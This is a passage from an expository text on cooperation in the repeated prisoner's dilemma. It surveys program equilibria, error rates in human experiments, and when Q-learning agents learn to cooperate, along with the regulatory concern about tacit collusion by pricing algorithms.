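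Oesterheld compares the program to Tit for Tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent. The chain of simulations resembles a repeated game that ends with probability g after each round, so δ, the probability of another round, is 1 − g. Tit for Tat deters defection when δ is at least 2/3, so two copies of Oesterheld's program are in equilibrium when g is at most 1/3. Against a program that always defects, his program averages 1 − g points and the defector 1 + 4g. With g = 1%, these are 0.99 and 1.04, so the random cooperation lowers his program's score very little.

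The random moves here are not errors, because they can only turn a D into a C. If each run, real or simulated, also had a 1% chance of producing the wrong move, g would have exactly the same effect as q in Generous Tit for Tat. Two programs with g = 1% would then cooperate only 66% of the time, and two with g = 10% would cooperate 91.5% of the time. So a value of g just large enough to end the simulation can be too small to correct errors.

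The two agents don't need to submit the same program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program also forms a cooperative equilibrium with programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will. One such program cooperates only with opponents that it can prove would defect against an unconditional defector. Because Oesterheld's program occasionally cooperates with such a defector, this program has to accept proof that its opponent would defect with high probability.

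With three agents, the method's simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues explain that a program that simulates both of the others starts 2 − 2g new simulations on average, which is nearly two when g is small. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can coordinate how deep the simulations go and be sure of finishing. They can then also respond to more than one simulated earlier round.

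### Errors and cooperation among people

In experiments with people, researchers cannot observe the intended move, so they have to estimate errors from the choices. Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026), in *Rationality and Cooperation*, first gave 256 participants 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. They measured rationality by how consistent each person's decisions were with maximizing some stable preference. In each session, they divided the participants into quarters by this score. Participants then played the repeated prisoner's dilemma only with others from their own quarter, but were not told this.

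The payoffs were T = 50, R = 48, P = 25 and S = 12, and after each round there was a 75% chance of another. The participants played 30 such games, with 98 rounds in total. In the very first round, rationality did not predict who cooperated. In the later games, cooperation approached 80% among the most rational quarter of participants and was around 50% in the other three quarters.

Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues then modeled each participant as a finite automaton that can fail in two ways. In an action error, the player makes the wrong move for the current state. In a transition error, the player goes to the wrong next state, for example by forgetting that the partner has just defected. The table gives their estimates for the two halves of the session.

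| Estimate | Lower three quarters, first half | Lower three quarters, second half | Top quarter, first half | Top quarter, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action errors | 12.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 2.4% |
| Transition errors | 3.9% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Share playing Always Defect | 39% | 40% | 22% | 15% |
| Share playing Tit for Tat | 26% | 26% | 31% | 36% |
| Share playing Grim Trigger | 25% | 27% | 33% | 43% |

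At the second-half rates, two players from the top quarter would finish a four-round game without an action error about 82% of the time, compared with about 49% for two players from the lower quarters. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues conclude that rationality supports cooperation mainly by helping people carry out the strategy they intend.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference in cooperation. Participants in the top quarter also had more accurate partners, so the design can't separate the effect of a person's own rationality from that of their partner's. The researchers also allowed for only four strategies: the three in the table and Always Cooperate. Someone who deliberately forgave a defection, as Generous Tit for Tat does, would look like a Tit for Tat player making errors. Defecting on a cooperator gained only 2 units, so with these payoffs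 and a 75% chance of another round, a player could forgive up to 89% of defections without giving a partner a reason to defect.

People also change their strategies in response to errors. In *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2021) used the same payoffs with 214 participants, grouping some by intelligence and mixing the others. More intelligent players made fewer errors, and they were less likely to return to cooperation after a partner's defection when they played in mixed groups. Less intelligent players earned more in mixed groups than among themselves. In the paper's model, more frequent errors lead players towards harsher strategies, especially Always Defect.

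A 2012 experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber found that people become more forgiving when the experimenters flip some of the moves. Proto and colleagues, who cite the experiment, suggest that players see no point in punishing a partner for an error the partner could not have prevented. The same reasoning applies to programs with a fixed error rate, because retaliation can make deliberate defection unprofitable but cannot reduce that rate.

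## Learning agents that remember the last round

A learning agent has to discover its own rule from the payoffs it receives, whereas a designer writes forgiveness into Generous Tit for Tat. An agent that remembers the last round can learn both to retaliate and to forgive. Whether two such agents learn to cooperate depends on the payoffs, their starting estimates, how often they explore and, less obviously, how noisy their estimates are.

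### How the agent updates its estimates

The agent's state s is the last joint move, CC, CD, DC or DD, with its own move first. In each state it keeps one Q-value for C and one for D, which makes eight in all. After playing move a in state s, it updates only the Q-value for that pair:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (payoff + δ × highest Q-value in the new state)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single round shifts the estimate. Suppose α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, and the agent rates D after CC at 20. It defects against a cooperator, earns 5 points and reaches the state DC, where it rates its best move at 10. The new estimate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 10) = 19.4. The rating of D falls even though the agent has just earned the highest payoff in the game, because the state that follows has a low value.

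### Which rules are stable

A rule that uses only the last round picks one of two moves in each of the four states, so there are 16 such rules. A rule is stable if two agents that follow it and have accurate estimates still rate its moves highest. According to *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, only three rules can be stable: Always Defect, Grim Trigger and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. The table gives the conditions under which each is stable when the agents don't explore.

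| Rule | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Stable when | With 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | D | D | D | D | always | always |
| Grim Trigger | C | D | D | D | δ > (T − R)/(T − P) | δ > 1/2 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | C | D | D | C | δ > (T − R)/(R − P) | never |
| Tit for Tat | C | D | C | D | never | never |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C | never | never |

Tit for Tat fails because it responds only to its partner's last move. An agent that has just cooperated with a Tit for Tat partner has the same prospects after CC as after CD, so its best move is the same in both states. But Tit for Tat plays C after CC and D after CD, so one of these replies must be wrong unless δ makes C and D exactly equal in value.

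Against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, an agent that defects after CC earns T, then P when both agents defect, and then returns to cooperation. Cooperating would have earned it R twice. Cooperation is therefore better when R + δR > T + δP, which gives the condition in the table. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this becomes 3 + 3δ > 5 + δ, or δ > 1, which no discount factor satisfies. The defector gains 2 points in the first round and loses 2 in the next, when they count for less. Raising R from 3 to 4 would lower the required δ to 1/3.

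Grim Trigger is therefore the only cooperative rule that can be stable with the usual payoffs, but it works badly when agents explore. With a memory of one round, it cooperates only if both agents cooperated in the last round, so a pair that has stopped cooperating resumes only if both agents happen to play C in the same round. If each agent plays its lower-rated move in 5% of rounds, a cooperating pair stops about once in ten rounds, and a pair that has stopped resumes once in 400.

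### From mutual defection to cooperation without a random move

*Self-Play Q-learners* proves that optimistic starting values lead learners out of Always Defect even if they never explore. Both agents choose their moves from one shared table of Q-values.

In the paper's experiments, defecting gains 0.2 points against either move, and mutual cooperation pays 1.6 points more than mutual defection. Setting P to 0 gives T = 1.8, R = 1.6 and S = −0.2. This is a mild dilemma: Win-Stay, Lose-Shift needs a δ of only 0.125, and the experiments use 0.6. The agents start at DD and rate D above C in every state. The proof also requires two starting values to lie within these limits:

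| Starting value | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| C after DD | P/(1 − δ) = 0 | (P + δR)/(1 − δ²) = 1.5 |
| C after CC | (P + δR)/(1 − δ²) = 1.5 | R/(1 − δ) = 4 |

The agents must also rate D after DD below C after CC. The limit of 0 is the value of permanent mutual defection, and 4 is the value of permanent cooperation. The limit of 1.5 is the value of defecting after CC when the agents alternate between CC and DD.

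The next table follows one set of starting values that meets these conditions, with α = 0.1.

| Time | D after DD | C after DD | D after CC | C after CC | Rule the agents now follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 3.00 | Always Defect |
| After round 17 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 3.00 | Lose-shift |
| After round 19 | 0.999 | 1.27 | 3.23 | 3.00 | Lose-shift |
| After round 21 | 0.999 | 1.50 | 2.99 | 3.00 | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
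| In the long run | 0.999 | 1.69 | 2.99 | 4.00 | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |

For 17 rounds, both agents defect and earn less than they expected, so their rating of D after DD drops until it is below their rating of C. They then alternate between cooperating after DD and defecting after CC. Defecting again earns less than they expected, and after two such cycles their rating of D after CC is also below that of C, so they cooperate in every round from round 22. They switch moves each time because no poor result has yet lowered their rating of the untried move.

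These agents follow Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, but they never reach CD or DC. Their readiness to punish a defection therefore comes entirely from their starting values, and they have never tested it in play.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With the same payoffs, an agent that first learned against a random partner would value D at 2.25 and C at 2.05 in every state. These values break two of the conditions, because the value of C after DD starts above 1.5 and the value of D after DD starts above that of C after CC. Yet by the same calculation, two such agents would cooperate permanently from round 10.

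### What exploration does to this route

With exploration, the learners very probably reach a cooperative rule in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α, if ε and α are small enough. Lose-shift counts as cooperative in the theorem, although two lose-shift agents cooperate in only half of all rounds.

To test this, the researchers ran 100 pairs of learners for 2,000 rounds at each combination of ε and α, starting from optimistic values. Cooperation was most likely when both settings were small. At ε = 0.2, no run ended in cooperation.

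The paper attributes the failure at ε = 0.2 to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift becoming unstable, but by the paper's own formula, the rule remains stable with these payoffs until ε reaches about 0.26. Noisy estimates may explain the discrepancy. Without exploration, cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth 0.76 points more than defecting. At ε = 0.2 the advantage is only 0.12 points, and with a learning rate of 0.1, a single unexpected defection shifts the estimate by about 0.2 points.

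The researchers also replaced the table with a small neural network, as in deep Q-learning. They trained it for 500 iterations against a random partner, then against itself while ε fell from 0.5 to 0.01. The network went from Always Defect to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift in about 6,000 iterations. Nobody chose its starting values by hand, so the result does not depend on carefully set numbers.

The main limitation is that the proof covers only self-play, where both agents share a table and so switch to C in the same round. If each had its own table and one rated C after DD slightly lower, that agent would still be defecting when its partner first played C. The partner would earn −0.2 and the defector 1.8, which would reinforce the defector's choice of D.

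### How much exploration cooperation can survive

Pairs of learners with separate tables can also reach cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied such pairs and separated three influences: whether a cooperative rule is stable, how readily learning leads to it, and what noise in learning adds. Their agents use Expected SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but values the next state by the average of the two moves' Q-values, weighted by how often the agent plays each, rather than by the higher one.

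Barfuss and Meylahn define ε as the probability of choosing at random between the two moves, so an ε of 0.2 in *Self-Play Q-learners* corresponds to 0.4 in their paper.

With R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, the condition for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is δ > (1 − 0.3ε)/[2(1 − ε)²]. The table gives results for this strategy and Grim Trigger. Always Defect is stable throughout.

| ε | δ needed for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | δ at which Grim Trigger is stable |
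|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | above 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.99 |
| 0.1 | above 0.60 | 0.38 to 0.90 |
| 0.2 | above 0.73 | 0.43 to 0.87 |
| 0.3 | above 0.93 | 0.50 to 0.89 |
| 0.4 | unattainable | 0.59 to 0.94 |

Once the exploration rate ε exceeds about 0.33, no discount factor δ below 1 is high enough to sustain Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. Random moves weaken the link between an agent's current move and what happens next, so the agent must care more about the future for the same threat to deter it from defecting. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the strategy requires a δ of 1 even without exploration, and exploration raises that requirement further.

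The upper limit on δ for Grim Trigger is more surprising, since patience normally helps cooperation. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, two Grim Trigger agents at DD each play C by chance in 5% of rounds. An agent that deliberately plays C gives up about 0.2 points on average, but the 5% chance that its partner plays C in the same round and restarts cooperation is worth about 0.4 points. A very patient agent therefore stops following Grim Trigger after DD. At these settings, a little exploration makes Grim Trigger, the less forgiving of the two cooperative rules, unstable, and only Always Defect and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift remain stable.

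### Why noisy estimates help

A stable rule is of little use if agents rarely learn it. Barfuss and Meylahn first gave their agents exact knowledge of the average payoff of each move against the partner's current rule. With a learning rate of 1, each agent discards its old estimates and switches to the best reply. At most four of the 256 possible pairs of rules (1/64) then lead to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, whatever the payoffs, δ and ε.

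With lower learning rates and the same exact knowledge, the outcome depended on the starting values. Each combination of settings was tested with 250 random sets of starting values and δ = 0.99. When α and ε were both below 0.1, up to 40–50% of these sets led to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. At higher values of α or ε, more than half led to Always Defect.

Finally, the agents estimated the averages from rounds they actually played. Each agent collected a batch of rounds (4,096 in one experiment) and then updated its Q-values once. The share of pairs playing Win-Stay, Lose-Shift rose to over 80%, even though α was 0.3, higher than the values that had worked best with exact averages.

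| How the agents learn | Share reaching Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
|---|---|
| Exact averages, learning rate of 1 | at most 1.6% |
| Exact averages, lower learning rate | up to 40–50% |
| Averages estimated from rounds played | over 80% |

The extra noise in the last row is sampling noise, which is distinct from the random moves. Agents with exact averages also explore, but their averages use the exact probability that a random move will coincide with one of their partner's. Agents that sample estimate this from the rounds they played. Suppose two agents at Always Defect explore with ε = 0.1. In a batch of 4,096 rounds, each will play C after DD about 185 times, and its partner will also cooperate in about nine of those rounds. In some batches the number will be 15 and in others three, so the agent sometimes overestimates the value of C.

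Such misjudgments could make agents abandon any of the three rules. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that Win-Stay, Lose-Shift withstands them better than Always Defect and Grim Trigger. In their simulations, the share of pairs following Win-Stay, Lose-Shift kept rising, while the shares following the other two first rose and then fell. They have no theory of the fluctuations to confirm this explanation. The result held across many combinations of batch size, α and ε, with shares close to 100% in a large proportion of them. However, an exploration rate of ε = 0.3 led to little cooperation, and very low rates slowed learning.

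Learners that update after every round need about a million rounds before cooperation appears, and learners that use batches need about 100,000. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that Sandholm and Crites, whose pairs of Q-learners had trouble cooperating, ran their experiments for too few rounds and with too little exploration. If so, some reports that independent learners end in mutual defection may describe an early stage of learning.

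### How exploration and payoffs trade off

The stability condition shows where cooperation can last, but not where agents will learn to cooperate. Schaefer (2023) looked for that boundary in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* by simulating Q-learners with separate tables. The simulations covered 150,000 combinations of payoffs, δ, α and ε, with 100 games of a million rounds for each combination. α and ε ranged from 0.01 to 0.1, and ε was again the probability of choosing at random between the two moves.

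Schaefer's measure is based on the risk of cooperating. Suppose an agent's partner plays either Grim Trigger or Always Defect, and let p be the probability of Grim Trigger at which the agent does equally well by playing either strategy itself. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9, p is 1/17, or about 6%. When p is low, an agent can do better on average by cooperating even if few partners cooperate.

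From a model in which successful strategies spread despite random shocks, Schaefer derives the ratio between the pull towards cooperation and the pull towards defection. It works out as (1 − p)³(1 + p)/[p³(2 − p)]. In the simulations, cooperative strategies began to appear when this ratio reached

K × ε × δ/(1 − δ),

where K is a correction that Schaefer estimated separately for each learning rate. It is about 31 at α = 0.01 and about 1,400 at α = 0.1. The required ratio is proportional to ε, so ten times as much exploration requires a pull towards cooperation that is ten times as strong relative to the pull towards defection. The table converts this into the highest p at which cooperation should appear when δ = 0.9.

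| Learning rate | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 7% |

Ten times as much exploration roughly halves the risk that the learners can bear. Faster learning has an even larger effect.

The formula is a fit to simulations, not a theorem. It is most accurate when δ and the reward for cooperation are well above the minimum that Grim Trigger needs. Schaefer simulated only rewards above the midpoint between P and T, so the usual payoffs, with R exactly at the midpoint, fall just outside the tested range. The result also depends on the definition of cooperation, which includes pairs that alternate between CC and DD but excludes pairs that play Grim Trigger, since these don't recover from mutual defection.

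Schaefer also repeated the simulations with pessimistic starting values. Fewer pairs cooperated, but cooperation began to appear at about the same boundary. The starting values therefore seem to affect how often learners cooperate more than which payoffs make cooperation possible.

### Q-learners compared with people

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared Q-learners with people in twelve versions of the game. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R set at 32, 40 or 48, and δ was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. They combined new experiments on 240 people with data from earlier studies. For each version, they trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners that remembered one round. Exploration faded over time, and training ended after a billion rounds, or earlier if neither learner had changed its rule for 100 million rounds.

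People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. People's highest cooperation rate was about 90%, while the Q-learners never exceeded 60%. The contrast was sharpest at δ = 0.75 and R = 40, where people cooperated about 60% of the time and Q-learners 0.35% of the time.

Kasberger and colleagues then increased exploration, so that each Q-value received about 1,000 purely random trials during training instead of 20. The table shows how many percentage points higher the cooperation rate was for people than for the learners in the six versions with the highest δ.

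| δ | R | Lead of people, less exploration | Lead of people, more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 32 | 27 | 36 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 41 | 60 |
| 0.90 | 48 | 23 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 14 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 27 | −2 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 28 | −4 |

More exploration made the learners more cooperative when the reward for mutual cooperation (R) was high and less cooperative when it was low. When R = 32 and δ = 0.95, 92% of the learners that explored more ended at Always Defect. Kasberger and colleagues find this notable because they consider Win-Stay, Lose-Shift an equilibrium there. But that rule is stable only if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − P), which is 18/7 for these payoffs. Since δ can't exceed 1, the rule can't be stable, and more thorough learners have good reason to abandon it. When R = 40, the minimum δ is 2/3, yet the learners almost never cooperated at δ = 0.75, so meeting the condition doesn't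 guarantee cooperation.

People and the learners also used different strategies to cooperate. When R was at least 40 and δ at least 0.9, between 83% and 95% of people played some form of Tit for Tat or Grim Trigger. The learners mostly played Win-Stay, Lose-Shift or the lose-shift rule, with some Tit for Tat. Lose-shift was so common at R = 48 that cooperation fell when δ rose from 0.9 to 0.95. Lose-shift became rarer when the learners kept exploring in at least 5% of rounds, because they then learned more accurately what other moves would earn.

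Tit for Tat's presence seems to contradict the proof that it can't be stable. One likely explanation is that these learners eventually stop exploring. Two agents that cooperate in every round then no longer visit CD, DC or DD, so they can't correct a poor choice in those states.

The way learners were matched also affected their strategies. Each had trained with a single partner, whereas people changed partners after every game. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched the learners within larger groups, lose-shift disappeared and Grim Trigger became the most common cooperative strategy, but people still cooperated more than the learners did.

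Schaefer had found a closer resemblance between people and Q-learners: their cooperation rates had a correlation above 0.8 across 24 sets of payoffs and discount factors from laboratory experiments. The two findings are compatible, because a correlation shows that both groups respond similarly to better incentives, not that they cooperate equally often or use the same strategies.

### Why regulators call it collusion

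Suppose the two agents set prices for competing shops. C means keeping the price high, and D means undercutting the other shop. Mutual cooperation then brings both shops a higher profit at their customers' expense. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* contrasts machine learning researchers, who usually want agents to cooperate, with economists, who regard cooperation between sellers as harmful to consumers and a violation of antitrust law.

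The concern is tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without agreeing to. The paper cites reports by the OECD and Canada's competition authority that raise this possibility for pricing algorithms. By 2015, a third of the largest independent sellers on Amazon were using automated pricing. The paper also describes a study of German gas stations, where such tools spread after 2017. Profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted them, as one would expect if the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

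Learners that can't remember the last round may also keep prices high for a time, but they can't punish a rival that undercuts them, so a firm that noticed this could profit by lowering its price. If the learners have learned to retaliate, as in a stable pair of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift agents, neither firm can gain by undercutting, and high prices can last even when both firms are looking for a more profitable strategy.

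Slow learning gives some protection against collusion. If each firm changes its price once an hour, the million rounds that Barfuss and Meylahn report for learners without batches would take about 114 years, and the 100,000 rounds for learners with batches would take about 11 years. Barfuss and Meylahn advise regulators to consider the speed of learning as well as its outcome. But a firm can train its algorithm in a simulated market before using it. If two competitors bought the same pricing program, already trained against a copy of itself, they would be close to the self-play setting in which the proof of cooperation holds.

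## Learning agents that do not remember the last round

The simplest Q-learner keeps only two Q-values, one for C and one for D, instead of a separate pair for each possible last round. It cannot follow a rule of retaliation because it cannot base its next move on its partner's last move.

A learning agent that does not remember the last round ought to end up defecting, because defection earns more than cooperation against any partner that cooperates with a fixed probability. Two such agents can therefore cooperate only while their estimates of what each move earns are wrong. These estimates are often wrong because an agent updates the estimate for a move only when it plays that move. It plays its preferred move in nearly every round and the other only when it tries it at random, so its estimate for the other move can be badly out of date.

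### One cycle, round by round

The table shows two agents learning with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. With these parameters, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 30 and permanent mutual defection is worth 10. Each row gives the Q-values after the round.

| Round | Moves | First agent: C | First agent: D | Second agent: C | Second agent: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 25.00 | 25.20 | 25.00 | 25.20 |
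| 1 | DD | 25.00 | 25.05 | 25.00 | 25.05 |
| 2 | DD | 25.00 | 24.90 | 25.00 | 24.90 |
| 3 | CC | 25.05 | 24.90 | 25.05 | 24.90 |
| 4 | CC | 25.10 | 24.90 | 25.10 | 24.90 |
| 5 | DC (random D) | 25.10 | 25.17 | 24.85 | 24.90 |
| 6 | DD | 25.10 | 25.02 | 24.85 | 24.75 |
| 7 | CC | 25.15 | 25.02 | 24.90 | 24.75 |

A value of 25 means 2.5 points a round. Mutual defection earns each agent only 1, so the value of D falls in rounds 1 and 2 until it is below the value of C, which neither agent has played. Both then switch to C. In round 5 the first agent plays D at random. It earns 5 points, which raises its value of D above its value of C, while the second agent earns 0 and its value of C falls below its value of D. Both defect in round 6, earn less than their values imply, and return to C.

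From round 4 to round 7, the moves match those of two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift agents after an error. The learners with memory in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* learn that strategy as a rule, but these agents only happen to produce the same pattern. After a longer run of CC, the value of C would exceed that of D by enough for both agents to keep cooperating after a single random defection, which would then gain the defector 2 points. But each such gain raises the value of D, so a later random defection is more likely to interrupt cooperation.

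Compte (2023) explains in *Q-learning with biased policy rules* why the agents tend to change moves at about the same time. As long as their values lie between those of permanent defection and permanent cooperation, the outcomes CC and DD shift both agents towards C, while CD and DC shift both towards D. The two agents' shifts after CD are nearly equal in the table because the value used there, 2.5, is midway between the payoffs of 0 and 5. At other values the shifts differ more, and one agent can come to prefer C while the other still prefers D.

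### Simulations with a shared pool

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied this process in a game where each agent has $2 and can pay it into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and split equally between the agents whether or not they contributed. This gives T = 2 + g, R = 2g, P = 2 and S = g. With g = 1.8, the payoffs are 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8, so defecting gains only 0.2.

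They simulated pairs of learners with α = 0.05, δ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of choosing at random between the two moves. They report 1,000 simulations for each value of g in their chart, but 100 in their text. The starting values were higher than the value of permanent cooperation. The learners settled on mutual defection only when g was low. At higher values of g, they cooperated most of the time, with irregular but recurring spells of defection. These spells were short because the value of D fell almost as soon as both agents defected.

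To find out when this happens, Banchio and Mantegazza approximated the learners by a system that changes continuously, as if the agents made many tiny updates. If both agents start with the same values, cooperation is possible only when ε is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). The table uses this formula and their formula for the share of time the agents prefer C.

| g | Cooperation possible if ε is below | Share of time preferring C at ε = 0.1 |
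|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10 | none |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.67 | 99% |

At ε = 0.1, g must exceed about 1.105. In the continuous version, the agents reach a balance where C and D have equal value, and they divide their time between the two. In the simulations, this balance appears as a cycle, so cooperation comes and goes, though it can take up nearly all of the time.

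Banchio and Mantegazza call the link between the agents "spontaneous coupling". The agents explore independently, but their estimation errors are correlated because their payoffs depend on the same pair of moves. While both defect, each learns how D performs against a defector. Its estimate of C's value still dates from when its partner was cooperating, and this outdated estimate leads both agents back to cooperation.

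The coupling disappears if an agent updates both values at the same speed. An agent that knew the payoffs could do this by also working out what the other move would have earned. In round 1 of the first table, C would have earned 0, so the agent would have lowered its value of C from 25.00 to 24.77, and D would have stayed ahead. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners with equal update speeds never settle on a move that earns less than another whatever the opponent does, so in the prisoner's dilemma they learn to defect. The agents here cooperate because they learn less from each round than they could.

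Even when ε is low enough, some starting values lead to permanent defection. In the continuous version, the agents cannot escape it because they never experiment at exactly the same moment. The proof covers only agents that start with identical values. When the agents' starting values differ, the system can be chaotic, although Banchio and Mantegazza observed that it stayed near a similar balance.

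### Why defection can last

Compte starts his agents from mutual defection and asks whether they can leave it. He scales Q-values to read as points per round, and uses payoffs of T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = −0.5, with δ = 0.95.

Suppose D has a value of 1, its payoff when both agents defect. An agent that tries C alone earns −0.5, and repeated lone trials bring the value of C to 0.925. If both agents try C in the same round, each earns 2 and the value of C moves towards 1.05. With α = 0.5, one joint trial raises it to 0.9875, still below D. A second raises it to about 1.02, and both agents switch to C. A lone trial between the two undoes half of the gain from the first. The agents need three joint trials at α = 0.3 and nine at α = 0.1. If ε is 0.1, they make a joint trial only about once in 400 rounds.

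Compte ran 90 simulations of 10,000 rounds for each combination of α and ε. At α = 0.1, none of the pairs left mutual defection at any ε up to 0.2. The table gives results for faster learners.

| ε | Pairs that left defection, α = 0.3 | Pairs that left defection, α = 0.5 | Rounds of mutual cooperation, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 27% | 11% |
| 0.075 | 10% | 67% | 18% |
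| 0.1 | 20% | 92% | 16% |
| 0.15 | 47% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 100% | 7% |

At α = 0.5, raising ε from 0.075 to 0.2 let every pair escape defection but more than halved cooperation. Random moves end cooperative phases as well as defecting ones, and fast learners react strongly to each unexpected payoff. The agents again cycle between cooperation and defection, but with these payoffs they defect most of the time.

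Cooperative phases usually end in what Compte calls a disorganized phase. One agent begins to prefer D, and rounds of CD push the other towards D too. The agent whose values of C and D are closer then alternates between the two moves while its partner keeps defecting, which brings the agents back into step. If both switch to C at the same time, cooperation resumes. But each round of mutual defection lowers their values, and once these fall to about 1, the agents no longer have a reason to leave D when it earns them 1 point.

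A learner can get stuck even when its partner doesn't learn. Compte paired a learner with a slow, random version of Tit for Tat. When cooperating, this partner has a 5% chance of switching to defection after the learner defects and a 1% chance after the learner cooperates. When defecting, it has a 5% chance of returning to cooperation, but only after the learner cooperates. With T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.5, always cooperating averages 1.75 points a round. Starting from defection, the learner averaged between 1.07 and 1.26 points across twelve combinations of α and ε. Like Littman and Stone's learner without memory, it could not connect its partner's retaliation with its own earlier defections.

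### A fixed bias towards cooperation

Compte's remedy is to leave the Q-values alone and change how the agent chooses between them. An agent with bias b plays C whenever

Q(C) + b > Q(D).

The agent still explores at random with the same ε. Random exploration can play the lower-valued move however large the gap in value, and it is as likely to switch C to D as D to C. The bias only switches D to C, and only when C's value is less than b below D's. It therefore has the most effect in disorganized phases, when the two values are close.

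The calculation for leaving mutual defection suggests why a small bias is enough. At α = 0.5, one joint trial brings C's value to within 0.0125 of D's. If both agents have a bias larger than that, they switch to C after one joint trial instead of two. But if the bias b exceeds 0.075, an agent plays C even when lone trials have brought C's value down to 0.925, so it keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects. Too large a bias therefore leaves the agent open to exploitation, as does too high a q in Generous Tit for Tat.

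Compte lets each agent's owner choose the agent's bias once, before play begins. A pair of biases is in equilibrium if neither owner could raise its agent's long-run average payoff by switching to another permitted bias. The owners needn't understand the game. A company might run two versions of its program and keep the one that earns more.

The table gives an agent's average payoff with α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, again from 90 simulations of 10,000 rounds that started in mutual defection.

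| Own bias | Partner's bias 0 | Partner's bias 0.04 | Partner's bias 0.06 | Partner's bias 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.89 |
| 0.02 | 1.38 | 1.71 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 0.04 | 1.45 | 1.74 | 1.80 | 1.87 |
| 0.06 | 1.40 | 1.69 | 1.81 | 1.88 |
| 0.08 | 0.50 | 1.49 | 1.69 | 1.87 |

Two unbiased agents are not in equilibrium, because either could raise its payoff from 1.16 to 1.45 by adopting a bias of 0.04. Its partner's payoff would rise further, to 1.56. Mutual cooperation would rise from 16% to 50% of rounds, although the biased agent would be exploited in 9% of rounds and would exploit its partner in only 5%.

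There are two equilibria, one with both biases at 0.04 and the other with both at 0.06. The agents cooperate in 74% of rounds in the first and 81% in the second, compared with at most 18% from random exploration alone. An agent that lowered its bias from 0.04 to 0 would earn 1.56 instead of 1.74, because the pair would cooperate less. When both biases are 0.08, however, an agent gains by dropping its own to 0, earning 1.89 instead of 1.87. If only one agent has a bias of 0.08, its partner mostly defects, and mutual cooperation falls to 19%.

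The advantage of having a bias is more certain than the exact equilibrium values. In simulations ten times as long, the equilibria were at 0.02 and 0.04, and an agent gained slightly by lowering its bias from 0.06 to 0.04. In these longer runs, Compte also tested an agent with a bias of 0.02 towards defection. Against a partner with a bias of 0.04, that agent earned 1.10 points, while an agent that matched the partner's bias earned 1.77.

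In equilibrium, play still alternates between cooperation and disorganized phases, but the disorganized phases now end before the agents fall back into lasting defection. The agents therefore spend most of their time in mutual cooperation (CC).

### When a bias does not pay

At α = 0.1, two unbiased agents are in equilibrium, and so are two agents with a bias of 0.06. Each agent earns about 1.00 points in the unbiased pair and about 1.90 in the biased pair, but neither owner in the unbiased pair can gain if only that owner changes its program. So two companies that tested new versions separately might never find the better equilibrium.

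A bias is also unnecessary if the agents can leave defection easily. With S raised to 0.5 and α = 0.5, unbiased agents averaged 1.83 points over 100,000 rounds, and having no bias was the only equilibrium. Over 10,000 rounds, a bias of 0.02 was still worthwhile because the initial period of defection took up a larger share of the game.

Competition between owners can help or hurt cooperation, depending on which setting they can adjust. Compte's owners can change only the bias. In the prisoner's dilemma simulations in *Algorithmic collusion under competitive design* (2025), owners chose exploration levels strategically, which made collusion harder to sustain in equilibrium.

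### Shared and separate luck

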